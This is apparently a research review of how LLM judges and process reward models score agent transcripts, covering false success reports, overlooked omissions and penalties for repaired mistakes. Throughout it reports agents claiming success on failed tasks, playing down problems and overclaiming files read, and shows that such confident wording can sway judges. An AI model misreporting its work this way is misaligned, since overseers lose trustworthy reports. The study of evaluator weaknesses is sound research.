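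Advani's second set of runs contains no conversation. It comes from AppWorld, a benchmark in which coding agents operate simulated apps for email, shopping and payments. The agents finish by writing "success" or "fail" into a database field, so the labels do not depend on a list of phrases. Advani kept only the two agent designs that ever wrote "fail", which left 1,879 failed runs. The agents reported 1,425 of these as successes and 454 as failures. Three of the judges then read 200 of the runs, half reported as successes and half as failures, as bare sequences of calls such as "GET /amazon/cart".

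The ranking was mostly reversed here too, though less consistently. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an AUROC of 0.37 when given only the calls and 0.29 when given the task as well. Its AUROC fell to 0.27 when the prompt included a hint that read-only calls cannot complete a task that requires a change. With that hint, GPT-4o's AUROC rose from 0.39 to 0.54, while Llama 3.3-70B's fell from 0.51 to 0.38.

Advani attributes the AppWorld result to judges taking longer, more complex sequences as a sign of success. That fits the hard tasks, where false successes averaged 51 calls and honest failures 34, but not the easy tasks, where false successes averaged 23 and honest failures 37. The judges may also have reacted to signs of trouble. Honest failures more often contained repeated attempts at the same change, such as two or three orders in a row, and fresh starts after the agent had reported that it was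 done. Advani did not test this possibility, but if it is right, the AppWorld result is closer to the comparison between the candid and untested runs than the tau2-bench result is.

A small experiment in the study's appendix isolates the effect of wording. Advani took 50 honest failures and had GPT-4o rewrite only the closing message to claim success, leaving the tool calls unchanged. Among the 45 runs with explicit failure phrases, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each changed its verdict on 11, or 24%. With so few runs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 14% to 39%. The false claim was enough to change some verdicts, but in most runs the rest of the transcript outweighed it.

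Outside this experiment, Advani's transcripts are not paired, so the false successes and honest failures may differ in more than their reports. A false success may have completed most of a task and got one detail wrong, while an honest failure may have changed nothing. Telecom produced only 15 false successes, so few of those the judges read can have come from it, but many of the honest failures may have. The study also compares what agents said and did, not whether they ran a test. Even the rewritten messages change only how a failure is reported, not whether the transcript shows a failed test.

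How agents framed their problems also seemed to matter in *Gaming the Judge* (2026). Two groups of web agents were nearly equally successful, but judges rated the group that played down its problems as far more successful than it was.

Judges may rely less on an agent's account when they can inspect the work itself. R2E-Gym found that a judge trained for coding agents relied on the agents' written thoughts, but Li found no such effect for final messages. Li showed GPT-5 mini, GPT-6 Sol and Gemini 3.5 Flash code changes by 21 agent configurations on 100 issues. Each judge saw every change in three versions: the code change alone, the change with the agent's own final message, and the change with a message the same agent had written about a different issue.

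When the judges also saw the agent's own message, the share of failed repairs they accepted fell by 1.5 points for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 0.5 for GPT-5 mini, and rose by 0.6 for GPT-6 Sol. All three 95% intervals include zero, and the highest upper bound is an increase of 3.5 points. The unrelated message made no detectable difference either.

This is compatible with Advani's results. In a customer-service conversation, the finished work is a change in a database, which the judge sees only through tool calls, whereas Li's judges could read the code. Li also tested the effect of having a message at all, rather than comparing confident messages with candid ones. If most of the agents claimed success, the experiment provides little evidence about how a judge would treat an admission of failure.

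Judges can over-credit failed work even without any confident wording. Li's judges did so when they saw only the code, and they were more lenient towards abler agents. On the same issues, they accepted failed repairs from the better half of the agents at a rate 21 to 26 points higher than those from the other half. Abler agents' errors may simply look more like correct code.

### Credit for work that never happened

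Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) looked for over-crediting in a wider range of tasks in *OmniStepBench*. They ran 42 models on 233 tasks from 22 benchmarks, and a judge contributed to the score in 4,096 of the 9,218 runs. The judge, Qwen3.5-VL-Plus, read the task, a summary of the transcript, the files the agent produced and a list of criteria. They then used fixed rules to flag 182 positive scores for runs with little sign of real work, such as those where the agent had not written a file. A second judge, Claude Opus 4.6, reviewed these runs with the full transcript and found 143 of the scores unsupported.

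| What went wrong | Unsupported scores |
|---|---|
| The agent repeated the same steps until it ran out of context | 86 |
| The judge mistook the reference answer in its criteria for the agent's answer | 26 |
| The agent wrote text that looked like a tool call but executed nothing | 20 |
| The output was incomplete or malformed | 7 |
| The agent ran out of time | 4 |

In one run, the agent had the right answer but typed out the command to save it without running it, so the required file never existed. The judge gave full marks. In another, the agent answered that a table contained no anomalies, but the judge credited it with finding both of the anomalies listed in its criteria.

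Human experts scored 100 of the runs independently. On a scale from 0 to 1, the first judge's scores differed from theirs by 0.098 on average, and the corrected scores differed by 0.049.

For 90 of the 143 scores, the failure was visible because the agent either repeated itself until its context was full or ran out of time. The first judge may have overlooked some of these failures because it read only a summary of the transcript. Still, a visible failure did not reliably lower the agent's score, which is evidence against the idea that judges give too much credit only when a failure is hidden.

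The 143 scores are 3.5% of those that involved a judge. Of the 143, 124 came from the 12 open-weight models that Liu and colleagues ran on their own hardware, and only 19 from the 30 commercial models. The true rate of over-crediting could be higher, since the second judge reviewed only the runs the rules had picked out. The audit also could not have found over-punishing, because it examined only positive scores.

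### Do judges mark down stated doubt?

The honest failures in Advani's study deserved their low scores, so they cannot show whether judges also penalise candour when the work is good. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) tested something close to this with paired answers to factual questions. The researchers added phrases such as "I'm not sure" to an answer without changing its content, and asked judges whether it was correct. The judges had the reference answer, so they did not need to treat the agent's doubt as evidence.

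As a judge, GPT-4o accepted 92.7% of GPT-4's correct answers when the answers were plain and 73.7% when they expressed doubt. Llama-3-8B's acceptance rate fell from 95.0% to 47.8%. Llama-3-70B's rate fell by only 3 points, and GPT-4-turbo's rose by 2. Human judges were almost unaffected. They were 87.3% accurate on plain answers and 87.0% accurate on answers that expressed doubt. The effect could also reverse a comparison between models. With Llama-3-70B as the judge, the stronger of two models won 58.6% of comparisons when both gave plain answers, but only 22.8% after the researchers added doubt to the stronger model's answers.

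Since only the wording changed, these drops are excessive punishment. But the judges date from 2024, and reporting a failed test is different from expressing uncertainty about a fact. A failed test is evidence about the work, so a judge should respond to it.

More recent results on confidence are mixed. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) made one of two candidate answers sound more confident. Under an ordinary judging procedure, this raised the probability that the judge would choose that answer by 4 to 11 percentage points, depending on the model. The change was at most 2 points under one alternative procedure and 8 to 14 under another, so the judge's instructions can matter as much as the choice of model.

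In *JudgeProfile* (2026), the assertiveness of an answer predicted judges' preferences with 64.9% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. But judges also tended to prefer answers that acknowledged limitations (58.5%) or hedged (54.3%). These are correlations, and a thorough answer may contain both firm statements and caveats, but the results give no sign that judges generally dislike candour.

### Newer judges

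GPT-4o dates from 2024, and the newest of Advani's judges, Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025. No later study appears to have repeated the comparison between honest failures and false successes using the models of late 2026. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) found that the judges of 2026 hardly ever favour an answer because of its position, which was the best-known bias of earlier judges. But sentiment and signs of authority still affected their verdicts, so a confident report may still affect them too.

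Li's results on customer-service conversations from the predecessor of tau2-bench are the closest thing to an update. GPT-6 Sol accepted only 7% of failed conversations, while Claude Opus 5.5 accepted failures and rejected successes at rates of 25% to 28%. Both gave failed runs much less credit than GPT-5 mini did. Li did not separate the failed conversations by what the agent said at the end, so we can't tell whether these two judges still score an honest failure below a false success.

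A judge can also have a low acceptance rate because it is strict in general, and GPT-6 Sol rejected most of the successful conversations too. *RAILS* (2026) separates strictness from the ability to detect defects by using 30 pairs of cases. In each pair, the task, fix and wording are the same, but one case is sound and the other is defective. None of the nine judges cleared the sound cases more often than the defective ones. Some cleared none of the defective cases, but they refused the sound ones just as often. When a report contains only the agent's word, a judge can reject more bad work only by rejecting more good work too.

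Advani's two groups also leave out agents that say nothing about a gap in their work. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) has a separate category for them. The researchers had agents review collections of files and recorded which files each agent opened. Among agents that had not read everything, some falsely claimed to have read files in full (overclaiming), some disclosed the gap (admission) and some did not mention it (omission).

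The untested agent's reply makes a false claim about the function and omits that nobody tried a leap day. Advani's comparison covers the false claim but doesn't measure the omission.

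## Do judges notice a check that was never made?

A step judge could mark the untested run down without finding the bug, just by noticing that the agent never tried a leap day. If judges usually overlook such gaps, the untested run will score about as well as the clean run, and the candid run will score below both. No study appears to have measured this on coding transcripts. The closest evidence comes from judges that look for missing information in documents and judges that assess customer-service and phone agents.

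### Missing facts in clinical notes

Some doctors use AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the clinical note. In three audits by human reviewers, omissions made up between 54% and 86% of errors in such notes. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested whether a judge that reads both the consultation and the note can find the omissions.

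The researchers needed notes with a known gap. They couldn't assume that clinicians' notes were complete, because all 98 that they examined differed from the consultation in at least one important way. So they had a model list the facts established in each consultation, had other models check the list, and repaired the clinicians' notes to match it. They then made flawed copies of the repaired notes, which gave them 500 pairs. The flawed copy lacks one fact, such as an allergy to an antibiotic, in 298 pairs and contains an added or altered fact in the other 202.

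Fox and colleagues built eight judges from one GPT model by combining three choices. Half the judges checked only whether the consultation supported the note, while the other half also checked whether anything important was missing. Half answered yes or no, and the rest gave a score from 0 to 10. Half answered once, and the rest answered eight times and had their answers combined.

Each judge scored the two notes in a pair separately. When the flawed note had added or altered content, the judges scored it below the clean one in 79% to 94% of pairs, counting ties as half. For omissions the share was 50% to 63%, and guessing would give 50%. Some of the omitted facts still appeared elsewhere in the note, which made the omission harder to notice, but even when a fact was missing entirely, the best of the eight judges reached only 69%.

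In practice a judge sees only one note, without a matching version to compare it with. Two of the eight judges flagged 40% and 42% of the notes with an omission, but they also flagged 32% of the complete notes. The other six flagged fewer than 10% of the notes with an omission and nearly as many of the complete notes.

Two of the designs showed the same weakness when run on a Gemini model, scoring 0.95 and 0.96 for added or altered content but 0.55 and 0.68 for omissions. One of these Gemini judges had some success with single notes, flagging about 20% of those with an omission and at most 4% of the complete ones. People may have this weakness to a lesser degree. In a study of AI-drafted messages to patients, cited by Fox and colleagues, doctors caught omissions about as often as other errors, though they missed most of both.

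### Why rewording the prompt did not help

Telling the judge to report omissions helped, but it still failed to flag most notes with an omission. Fox and colleagues used a judge whose prompt included the line "omissions are NOT errors", and it flagged 16% of these notes. The judge flagged 13% after that line was deleted, and 26% after an explicit instruction to report omissions was added. But it flagged 12% of complete notes under all three wordings, and it still ranked only 56% of the pairs correctly.

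Asking the eight judges about completeness as well as accuracy made them flag more of the notes with omissions, but also more of the complete notes. An automatic optimiser that rewrote the prompts and kept the best-scoring versions found no improvement that held up on new consultations.

Fox and colleagues' explanation for this is that the judge can check an altered fact by comparing the sentence that contains it with the consultation, but a missing fact leaves no sentence to compare. Asking whether anything is missing doesn't give the judge a specific fact to look for. Rewording the question can make the judge more likely to flag any note without making it better at identifying the incomplete ones.

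*AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) had earlier found the same weakness in a much simpler task. It gave 14 models an original document and a copy with about a tenth of the lines removed, and asked which lines were missing. The documents were poems, sequences of numbers and code changes from GitHub. The score was F1, which is high only if a model finds most of the missing lines and lists few others. The best model averaged 71%, and none exceeded 40% on the code changes, although a short program could solve the task perfectly.

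Fu and colleagues also gave three of the models the reverse task of finding stray lines inserted into the text. All three scored about 99% on poems and at least 86% on code changes. When looking for missing lines, they had scored 30% to 74% on poems and no more than 40% on code changes.

Fu and colleagues suspected that the models missed deletions because attention, which a language model uses to draw on earlier parts of its input, cannot act on text that is not there. To test this, they put a marker reading "missing line" wherever they had deleted something. The average scores of the three models rose by 16 to 22 percentage points. The result fits their explanation but doesn't prove it, because the markers also show where the gaps are and how many lines are missing.

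The models in *AbsenceBench* date from 2025 or earlier, so its scores are weak evidence of what models in late 2026 can do. Fox and colleagues point out that a judge can't use markers, because whoever placed them would already have to know what was missing.

### Listing the facts and checking each one

Fox and colleagues had more success when they used a four-step pipeline to break the question of what is missing into a series of questions, each about whether a particular fact is present.

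1. A model reads only the consultation and lists the medically important facts, about 39 on average.
2. Another model removes duplicates and unsupported facts and grades the rest by importance.
3. The judge decides for each fact whether the note contains it.
4. The pipeline flags the note if any fact graded critical is absent.

The optimiser had found a similar method, in a prompt that told the judge to list the facts in the consultation and then look for each in the note. This prompt won one of the searches, but on the full set of notes it flagged 23% of those with an omission and 22% of the complete ones. Fox and colleagues had not allowed the judges to reason before answering, so the judge could not carry out the instruction. The same prompt worked much better when they ran it with reasoning. The automatic search never tried any prompt with reasoning, so its failure is weaker evidence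 than it first appears.

The table compares several judges on the same notes. A useful judge flags many notes with an omission and few complete ones.

| Judge | Share of omission pairs ranked correctly | Notes with an omission flagged | Complete notes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no judge, asked eight times about accuracy and completeness | 0.59 | 42.3% | 32.1% |
| Scoring judge, asked eight times about accuracy and completeness | 0.63 | 8.3% | 6.5% |
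| Unfiltered list of about 62 facts, flag if any is not fully covered | 0.81 | 99.0% | 98.7% |
| Pipeline, flag if a critical fact is absent | 0.80 | 24.6% | 2.7% |
| One prompt that lists facts and checks them, with reasoning | 0.67 | 36.9% | 6.2% |

Even the best method missed more than 60% of the incomplete notes. It did better on the omissions graded critical, catching 59% of them, while the pipeline caught 40%.

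The result for the unfiltered list shows how checking can go wrong even when the judge ranks pairs well. Nearly every good note leaves something out, so a judge that objects to any missing fact objects to almost every note. The pipeline had the same problem when it also flagged notes for missing facts of medium importance, catching 59% of the incomplete notes but flagging 36% of the complete ones.

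Averaging does not solve this. Notes with an omission contained 92.9% of the listed facts on average, compared with 95.3% for complete notes, because one missing fact among about 38 barely changes the total. In a smaller set of notes that Fox and colleagues had held back, a cut-off on the share of facts included caught 7.6% of the incomplete notes. The rule about critical facts caught 20.6% using the same verdicts, and each method flagged 2.1% of the complete notes. A judge's overall score for an agent's run may likewise barely change when a test is missing.

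The pipeline's method resembles the one Fox and colleagues used to build the benchmark, which could inflate its score. They offer three pieces of evidence against this. The unfiltered list used different prompts and a different model to extract the facts, and it ranked pairs just as well. The method that listed facts for the benchmark also recovered 646 of 650 facts that people had written down independently for the same consultations. Finally, a doctor reviewed ten notes on which the pipeline and the best of the eight judges disagreed, without knowing which verdict came from which, and agreed with the pipeline each time. But the doctor was one of the study's authors, and ten notes is a small sample.

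The figures also changed on 261 notes from real products. The pipeline flagged 52% of the notes with a confirmed omission and 22% of those in which reviewers had confirmed no problem. The single prompt flagged 85% and 44%. Some of these apparent false alarms may be real omissions that the reviewers missed, since real notes tend to have more than one gap.

### Checking only what one can name

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Judging Is Not Enumerating* that omissions are harder to find than errors for any reviewer, human or machine. Suppose a reviewer is given a list that should contain every correct answer to a question, and can always tell whether a given answer belongs on it. The reviewer needs only one check to reject a wrong answer on the list, but has to think of a missing answer before checking it.

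If there are too many possible answers to check them all, two different lists could agree on every answer the reviewer checked, and either could be the true one. The reviewer would have the same evidence in both cases, so it could not determine whether anything was missing.

This applies to the untested run, where a judge can examine every test the agent ran but can object to the missing leap-year test only if it identifies leap years as a case to test.

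As Chen and colleagues explain, the argument shows only that a reviewer can't be certain that nothing is missing. A reviewer can still notice a gap, and may well think of the missing answer. It may also know how many answers there should be, in which case it can tell that the list is incomplete without knowing what is missing. A judge of the date-parsing task only has to think of one important test that the agent didn't run, not establish that the agent ran every useful test.

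Chen and colleagues measured how often models notice missing items, using lists of words that share a meaning. They added two wrong words to some lists, removed two correct words from others, and asked models to correct them. Two Qwen2.5 models, with 7 and 14 billion parameters, removed 71% and 86% of the wrong words but restored only 10% and 15% of the missing ones. A version with 72 billion parameters restored 38%, but it also added an average of more than five words to lists that were already complete, so part of its apparent success came from adding words freely.

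It can be hard to say whether a word has a given meaning, so they repeated the test with unambiguous rules. GPT-5.1 saw 15 words, a rule such as "contains a double letter", and a proposed list of the words that fit. It caught 94% of the planted extra words and 64% of the missing ones. But it also removed words from 64% of the correct lists and added words to 54% of them. So it restored missing words only 9 percentage points more often than it added words to lists that needed none, and that difference could be due to chance.

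The naming argument can't explain this result, because the model was given all 15 words and could have checked each one. More likely, it didn't go through them. In a related test, GPT-5.1 had to write the list itself, and its F1 score rose from 0.67 to 0.98 when it could reason first.

### A skipped check in a written procedure

The results were very different in Mohammadi's simulated support desk. The scripted agent verifies the customer, looks up the order, reads the refund policy, checks whether the customer is eligible, issues the refund or passes the case on, and replies. One of the six inserted faults deleted the eligibility check from runs that ended in a refund. The step judge, a Qwen2.5 model with 14 billion parameters, flagged all 50 of these runs and none of the 100 clean ones.

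In 25 of the 50 runs, the agent also ignored a restocking fee and refunded too much, which gave the judge a second clue. In the other 25, the agent refunded the right amount and only the check was missing, and the judge flagged those runs too.

The outcome judge flagged 74% of the runs with the check deleted. It flagged the clean originals just as often, because deleting the check doesn't change the reply. Mohammadi calls the difference between these two rates paired discrimination, and here it was zero.

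The 74% reflects the outcome judge's general tendency to flag refunds. It flagged 23 of the 34 clean runs that ended in a refund, but only 10 of the 66 in which the agent passed the case on. The check could be deleted only from runs with a refund, which the judge tended to flag anyway.

A smaller step judge, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, also flagged all 50 runs without the check, and it caught 99% of all the inserted faults, compared with 86% for the larger model. But it flagged all 100 clean runs too. It would have flagged the 50 runs whether or not the check was missing, so its result provides no evidence that it detected any fault.

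The larger judge did notice the missing check, but the setup made it much easier to spot. The judge's prompt contained the desk's procedure as eight short rules, one of which was "Confirm eligibility before moving any money." The prompt also listed the possible kinds of fault, and its example of a skipped step was a refund without an eligibility check. The runs were only about six steps long and nearly identical.

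The judge did worse on unscripted runs. Mohammadi had the same 14B model act as the agent on 60 requests, and a rule-based checker found 13 runs in which it had stopped too early. As a step judge, the model flagged only 6 of the 13. In the other seven, the agent had looked up the order and then sent a reply that read like a solution, without completing the remaining steps. The judge missed these even though its prompt included the full procedure. Thirteen runs is a small sample, and a model may be unusually lenient when judging its own mistakes, but these unscripted failures are closer to how agents fail in practice.

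### When missing confirmation counts against the agent

Some judges make the opposite error and fail good work because the transcript doesn't prove it is good. In their study of phone agents, Wang and colleagues examined the runs that at least four of five judging methods got wrong. With GPT-5 mini as the judge, there were 48 such runs, and 30 were successes that had been marked as failures.

In 12 cases the judges relied too heavily on the last screenshot and overlooked earlier evidence that the agent had finished the task. In nine they didn't recognise what success looked like in that app. In seven the agent had changed something that didn't show in the screenshots. Those seven agents arguably lost credit for not checking their work, because opening a screen that displayed the change would have given the judges evidence of success. But the judges may have treated a change they couldn't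 see as one that hadn't happened, without noticing that a check was missing.

This strictness depends on the model. With Qwen2.5-VL-72B as the judge, at least four of the five methods misjudged 78 runs, 71 of which were failed runs that the judges had passed. The judges most often erred by accepting a partly finished task or overlooking a condition in the request, such as that a car park had to be the nearest one. In the date-parsing task, a judge like GPT-5 mini might penalize the agent for not testing leap years even if the function worked, while a judge like Qwen might pass the untested run.

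### Does a list of required checks make the difference?

These findings may differ because Mohammadi's judge had a list of required checks, while most of the judges of clinical notes had to work out for themselves what a note should contain. If so, judges catch a missing check when they know which checks to expect.

A direct test would give the same judge the same runs with and without the list. Mohammadi's study can't provide this comparison because every model judge in it had the written procedure. Fox and colleagues ran such a test on their held-back notes and found that the list alone helped only a little. A judge that gave each note one overall score ranked 57% of the omission pairs correctly without a list and 63% with the pipeline's list of facts in its prompt. When the judge instead gave a separate verdict on each fact, it ranked 79% correctly. By this measure, most of the improvement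 came from the separate verdicts.

Giving the judge time to reason did not substitute for giving it a list. Reasoning raised the judge's score without a list from 0.57 to 0.67, and with both it reached 0.70. The gap between omissions and other errors did not close, because the judges also got better at spotting added and altered facts.

Other results also suggest that a list is not enough. The models in *AbsenceBench* had the complete original document to use as a list, and GPT-5.1 had all 15 words and the rule.

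Mohammadi's experiments also give some support for going through the list item by item. In another of the inserted faults, the agent looked up the order a second time and never read the refund policy. The step judge flagged all 50 of these runs when its prompt told it to check each step, but 6 when it saw the same steps and procedure and had to judge only whether the reply was right. With the second prompt, it still flagged all 50 runs without an eligibility check, perhaps because paying out money without one is a more serious breach. The runs that skipped the policy also contain a visible clue, the repeated lookup, that a plain omission would lack.

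So the evidence supports a narrower version of the hypothesis, that judges can catch a missing check fairly reliably if they have a short list of required checks and must give a verdict on each. It is unclear how much the length of the list matters. Mohammadi's procedure had eight rules and a clinical note had dozens of facts, but the two tasks differ in too many other ways to isolate the effect of length.

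### Would a judge of coding work have such a list?

Nobody appears to have counted how often coding tasks come with a list of required checks. In some tasks, the developer tells the agent to run the project's tests before finishing, and a judge can then treat a missing test run like a missing eligibility check. But the developer in the date-parsing example asked only for a repair. In SWE-bench Verified, the agent gets only a bug report, and Li's re-examination suggested that some of the hidden tests may require more than the report specifies, so a judge could not always work out the required checks from the report.

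The judge could write its own list. Chen and colleagues tested a related skill by having models write tests from short descriptions of what a program should do. Tests written by Qwen2.5 models accepted only 19% to 42% of the correct solutions to one set of problems, mainly because the models had worked out the wrong expected results or invented requirements. But the models had chosen good inputs. When Chen and colleagues replaced the wrong expected results with the output of a correct program, the share of the 14B model's test suites that accepted that program rose from 21% to 69%. The suites that accepted it rejected about 95% of the faulty solutions and only about 4% of the other correct ones. The rest still rejected the correct program because they contained invented requirements.

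This is encouraging for the narrower job of noticing a missing test. A judge only has to name the input the agent should have tried, such as a leap day, and doesn't have to calculate the right output. No one seems to have tested whether judges notice missing tests when they read an agent's transcript.

A judge that writes its own list must also decide which missing tests are important enough to count. There is always another date to try, just as there is always another fact a clinical note could have included. If the judge objected to every missing test, it would fail almost every run, as the unfiltered list of facts did. The tests the agent did run could also make the gap harder to notice. The prompt that listed and checked facts flagged 53% of notes from which a fact had disappeared completely, but only 28% of those that kept a fragment of it. The untested run contains several passing tests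 of ordinary dates, which a judge might take as evidence that the agent had tested the function properly.

When people can define the required checks exactly, a program can look for them without a judge model. *GroundEval* (Flynt, 2026) does this for agents that answer questions from company records. Suppose someone asks whether a team wrote a review after an incident, and the agent answers no. The answer may be true, but the agent has no basis for it unless it searched the places where such a review would be. GroundEval compares the agent's recorded searches with a human-reviewed list of those places. For questions of this kind, the answer counts for 30% of the score and the search for 70%.

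In one of Flynt's cases, two leading models scored an agent's answer at 0.85 or higher, although the agent had never retrieved the document the answer depended on. GroundEval scored the answer 0. The case is better evidence about outcome judges than step judges, because only the record of tool calls shows that the agent never retrieved the document.

However, exact rules can be too rigid. Mohammadi's rule-based checker also caught all 50 runs without an eligibility check and raised no false alarms on the clean runs. But when Mohammadi added a rule that the agent must take every step in the scripted order, the checker rejected 27 of the 47 unscripted runs it had previously passed. In 17 of these, the agent had handed the case on without checking eligibility, and the written procedure requires that check only before a refund. Coding agents can reach a result in even more ways, so a fixed list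 of steps would probably reject more good work.

Coding transcripts also differ from clinical notes and support desks, where the fact missing from the note is in the consultation and the check the agent skipped is in the desk's procedure. The developer's request doesn't mention leap years, so the judge has to think of them from its own knowledge of dates. That could make missing tests harder to notice than missing facts. The difference might be small for a problem as well known as leap years, but many faults in real software are more obscure.

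A missing test, unlike a missing fact, also doesn't necessarily make the work worse. A note that omits the patient's allergy is a worse note, but a function that nobody tested on a leap day may work perfectly. Mohammadi's judge was right, under the desk's rules, to flag the 25 runs in which the agent refunded the right amount without the check. But a coding judge that treated every missing test as a failure would start punishing correct untested work too harshly, even though it would no longer give broken untested work too much credit.

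## Does a failure that was found and fixed still cost the agent points?

The clean and fixed runs of the date-parsing task deliver the same working function, but only the fixed run shows a failure, which the agent then repaired. Comparing these runs therefore tests for over-punishing. Nobody appears to have made this comparison with coding agents.

In the closest experiment, process reward models judge solutions to maths problems. These models score each step of a solution, whereas an outcome reward model gives the whole solution one score. Developers use the step scores to choose among solutions, to steer a model while it works, and to train models.

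### Labelling up to the first error

A process reward model learns from solutions whose steps are labelled right or wrong. *Beyond the First Error* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2025) explains that developers conventionally use every step of a correct solution but only the steps up to the first error in an incorrect one, and assume that everything after that error is wrong too. This convention suited earlier language models because they rarely went back over their work, so their later steps usually built on the mistake.

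Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, state the convention as a formal rule. Let yₜ be 1 if the first t steps of a solution contain an error, and 0 if they don't. For a solution with T steps, the rule is:

yₜ₊₁ ≥ yₜ

y(whole solution) = max(y₁, …, y_T)

The label can change from 0 to 1 but never back. In the fixed run, it becomes 1 when the agent writes the faulty table of month lengths and stays at 1 after the agent corrects the table and the test passes. The whole run therefore counts as wrong, although the function works. If a developer instead labels the run correct based on its outcome, the maximum is 0, so every step has to count as right, including the one that wrote the faulty table. Neither labelling describes a run in which the agent made a mistake and recovered. Jia and colleagues set self-correction aside in their main argument and propose a separate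 transformation for it.

Other recent methods have the same limitation. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) describes a solution of T steps only by the position of the first wrong step, or T + 1 if there is none, so it cannot record a repair. *Linking Process to Outcome* (2025) presents it as a strength that its model's score drops at the first error and stays low for the wrong steps that follow. The score should stay low while the steps are wrong, but a model that has learned only from solutions that stay wrong after the first error may also keep the score low after a repair.

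### Correct answers with a repaired mistake

Yang and colleagues tested this with two sets of solutions, all with correct final answers. Solutions in one set had only correct steps, while those in the other included wrong steps that the model later corrected. Three publicly available process reward models judged whether each solution was correct. Since every solution was correct, every rejection was a mistake.

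| Process reward model | Accepted when every step was right | Accepted when a mistake had been repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 98% | 88% |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 93% | 59% |
| MathShepherd-PRM-7B | 79% | 27% |

This is the most direct evidence that judges over-punish repaired failures, but the repairs may not explain the whole gap. Yang and colleagues don't describe the solutions as matched pairs, and models correct themselves more on harder problems. In another part of the study, solutions to primary-school problems averaged 7 steps and 2.5 words such as "rethink" or "reconsider", compared with 26 steps and 12 such words for competition problems. So the repaired solutions were probably longer and for harder problems, which could also make them harder to judge.

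The Qwen model's gap was small, but it may have passed most of the repaired solutions because it missed the mistakes in them rather than because it recognized the repairs. In a separate test on individual steps, it accepted 97% of the right steps, but only 63% of the steps it accepted were right. The other two models were strict in general, accepting fewer than 40% of the right steps.

A judge of coding transcripts also has better evidence than these models had. A process reward model has to assess whether a correction in a maths solution is right, while the transcript of the fixed run shows the same test failing before the edit and passing after it, so the penalty could be smaller.

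### Two ways to label a corrected mistake

Yang and colleagues replaced the convention with two rules for the steps after an error. Under *error propagation*, a step that builds on the mistake also counts as wrong. Under *error cessation*, a step counts as right if it corrects the mistake or starts again with a sound approach. In the fixed run, the edit that wrote the faulty table would therefore count as wrong, and the edit that corrected it would count as right.

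They had a language model apply these rules and trained a new process reward model on 1.7 million of the resulting labels. Choosing among 64 solutions to each problem in a standard maths test, the new model picked a correct one 81.6% of the time, compared with 77.8% for the best of the other models. But most of this improvement may not come from the treatment of repairs. In a smaller experiment, a version trained only on steps up to the first error scored 78.0%, and one trained on the same solutions with all their steps labelled scored 79.2%. With enough extra solutions to equalise the number of labels, the first-error version also scored 79.2%. On 30 harder problems, the version trained on all steps still led by seven correct answers to five, but that difference is too small to show much. The comparison of repaired and error-free solutions covered only the older models, so it's unclear whether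 the new labels close the gap.

Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, had the opposite worry, that mistakes get too much credit if a model later repairs them. Many developers label steps automatically by having a model continue a solution several times from a given step. The step counts as right if at least one continuation reaches the correct answer. But a capable model may notice the mistake in a wrong step and still reach the answer, so the wrong step counts as right.

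Xie and colleagues therefore had a language model check whether each successful continuation explicitly corrected the step. If it did, they counted the continuation as a failure for that step, even though its final answer was right. This raised the labels' agreement with human labels from 61% to 68% for one of the models that wrote continuations. Training a process reward model on the new labels also made it better at finding errors, raising its average F1 score from 30 to 44 out of 100. A further technique for cleaning the labels during training raised the score to 57.

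This treatment is reasonable for locating errors. The faulty table was a mistake whether or not the agent fixed it later, and a developer who wants to know where agents go wrong needs it labeled as one. Yang and colleagues' rules would also mark that step as wrong. The label is misleading only when someone uses it to judge the whole run, because the function the agent delivered doesn't contain the faulty table.

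When Xie and colleagues' model picked one of eight whole solutions by their average step score, the stricter labels raised its accuracy from 71.5% to 74.7%, and to 75.9% with the further technique. Taking the most common answer gave 75.8%. However, the solutions came from Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, which usually writes short solutions without revising them, so few of them may have contained a repaired mistake.

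### How combining step scores creates a penalty

Turning step scores into a score for the whole run requires a rule for combining them. Suppose run A has three steps, each scored 0.9. Run B has five, scored 0.9, 0.9, 0.2, 0.9 and 0.9, where the 0.2 is for a failed test whose cause the agent later fixed. The table also includes a run with five steps, each scored 0.9, to separate the effect of the two extra steps from the effect of the low score.

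| Rule | Run A: three steps at 0.9 | Five steps at 0.9 | Run B: five steps, one at 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.13 |
| Minimum | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| Mean | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.76 |
| Sum | 2.70 | 4.50 | 3.80 |
| Last step | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

Taking the product makes sense for a proof in which every step has to hold. It lowers run B's score by 0.14 for the two extra steps and by another 0.46 for the failed test. The minimum doesn't depend on length, but it drops by the full 0.70 for the failed test, however many good steps follow. The mean drops by 0.14, and the drop shrinks as the run gets longer. With 19 steps at 0.9 and one at 0.2, it is less than 0.04. The sum increases so much with length that run B scores higher than run A.

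Only the last-step rule scores the two runs equally. It works well if the judge considers everything before the last step when scoring it, including faults the agent never repaired. If the judge looks only at the last step, an agent that left a function broken could still score 0.9 by closing with a confident message.

In Xie and colleagues' comparison, most models ranked solutions by the mean step score, one by the minimum and one by the sum. Yang and colleagues used the last step's score to choose among solutions. If they also used it to compare repaired solutions with error-free ones, the penalty they found must have come from the models giving low scores to correct final steps, not from the combining rule.

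The rule also affects how the fixed run compares with the untested run, which delivers a broken function. If the judge can't find the fault by reading the code, it may give the faulty edit 0.9 in both runs, so the 0.2 appears only in the run where the agent tested its work. An untested run with three steps at 0.9 gets the same score as run A. The product, the minimum and the mean would then all rank the broken function above the repaired one. The judge also gives the low score to the wrong step, since the mistake was the edit and running the test was a good decision.

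### How judges of agents treat repairs

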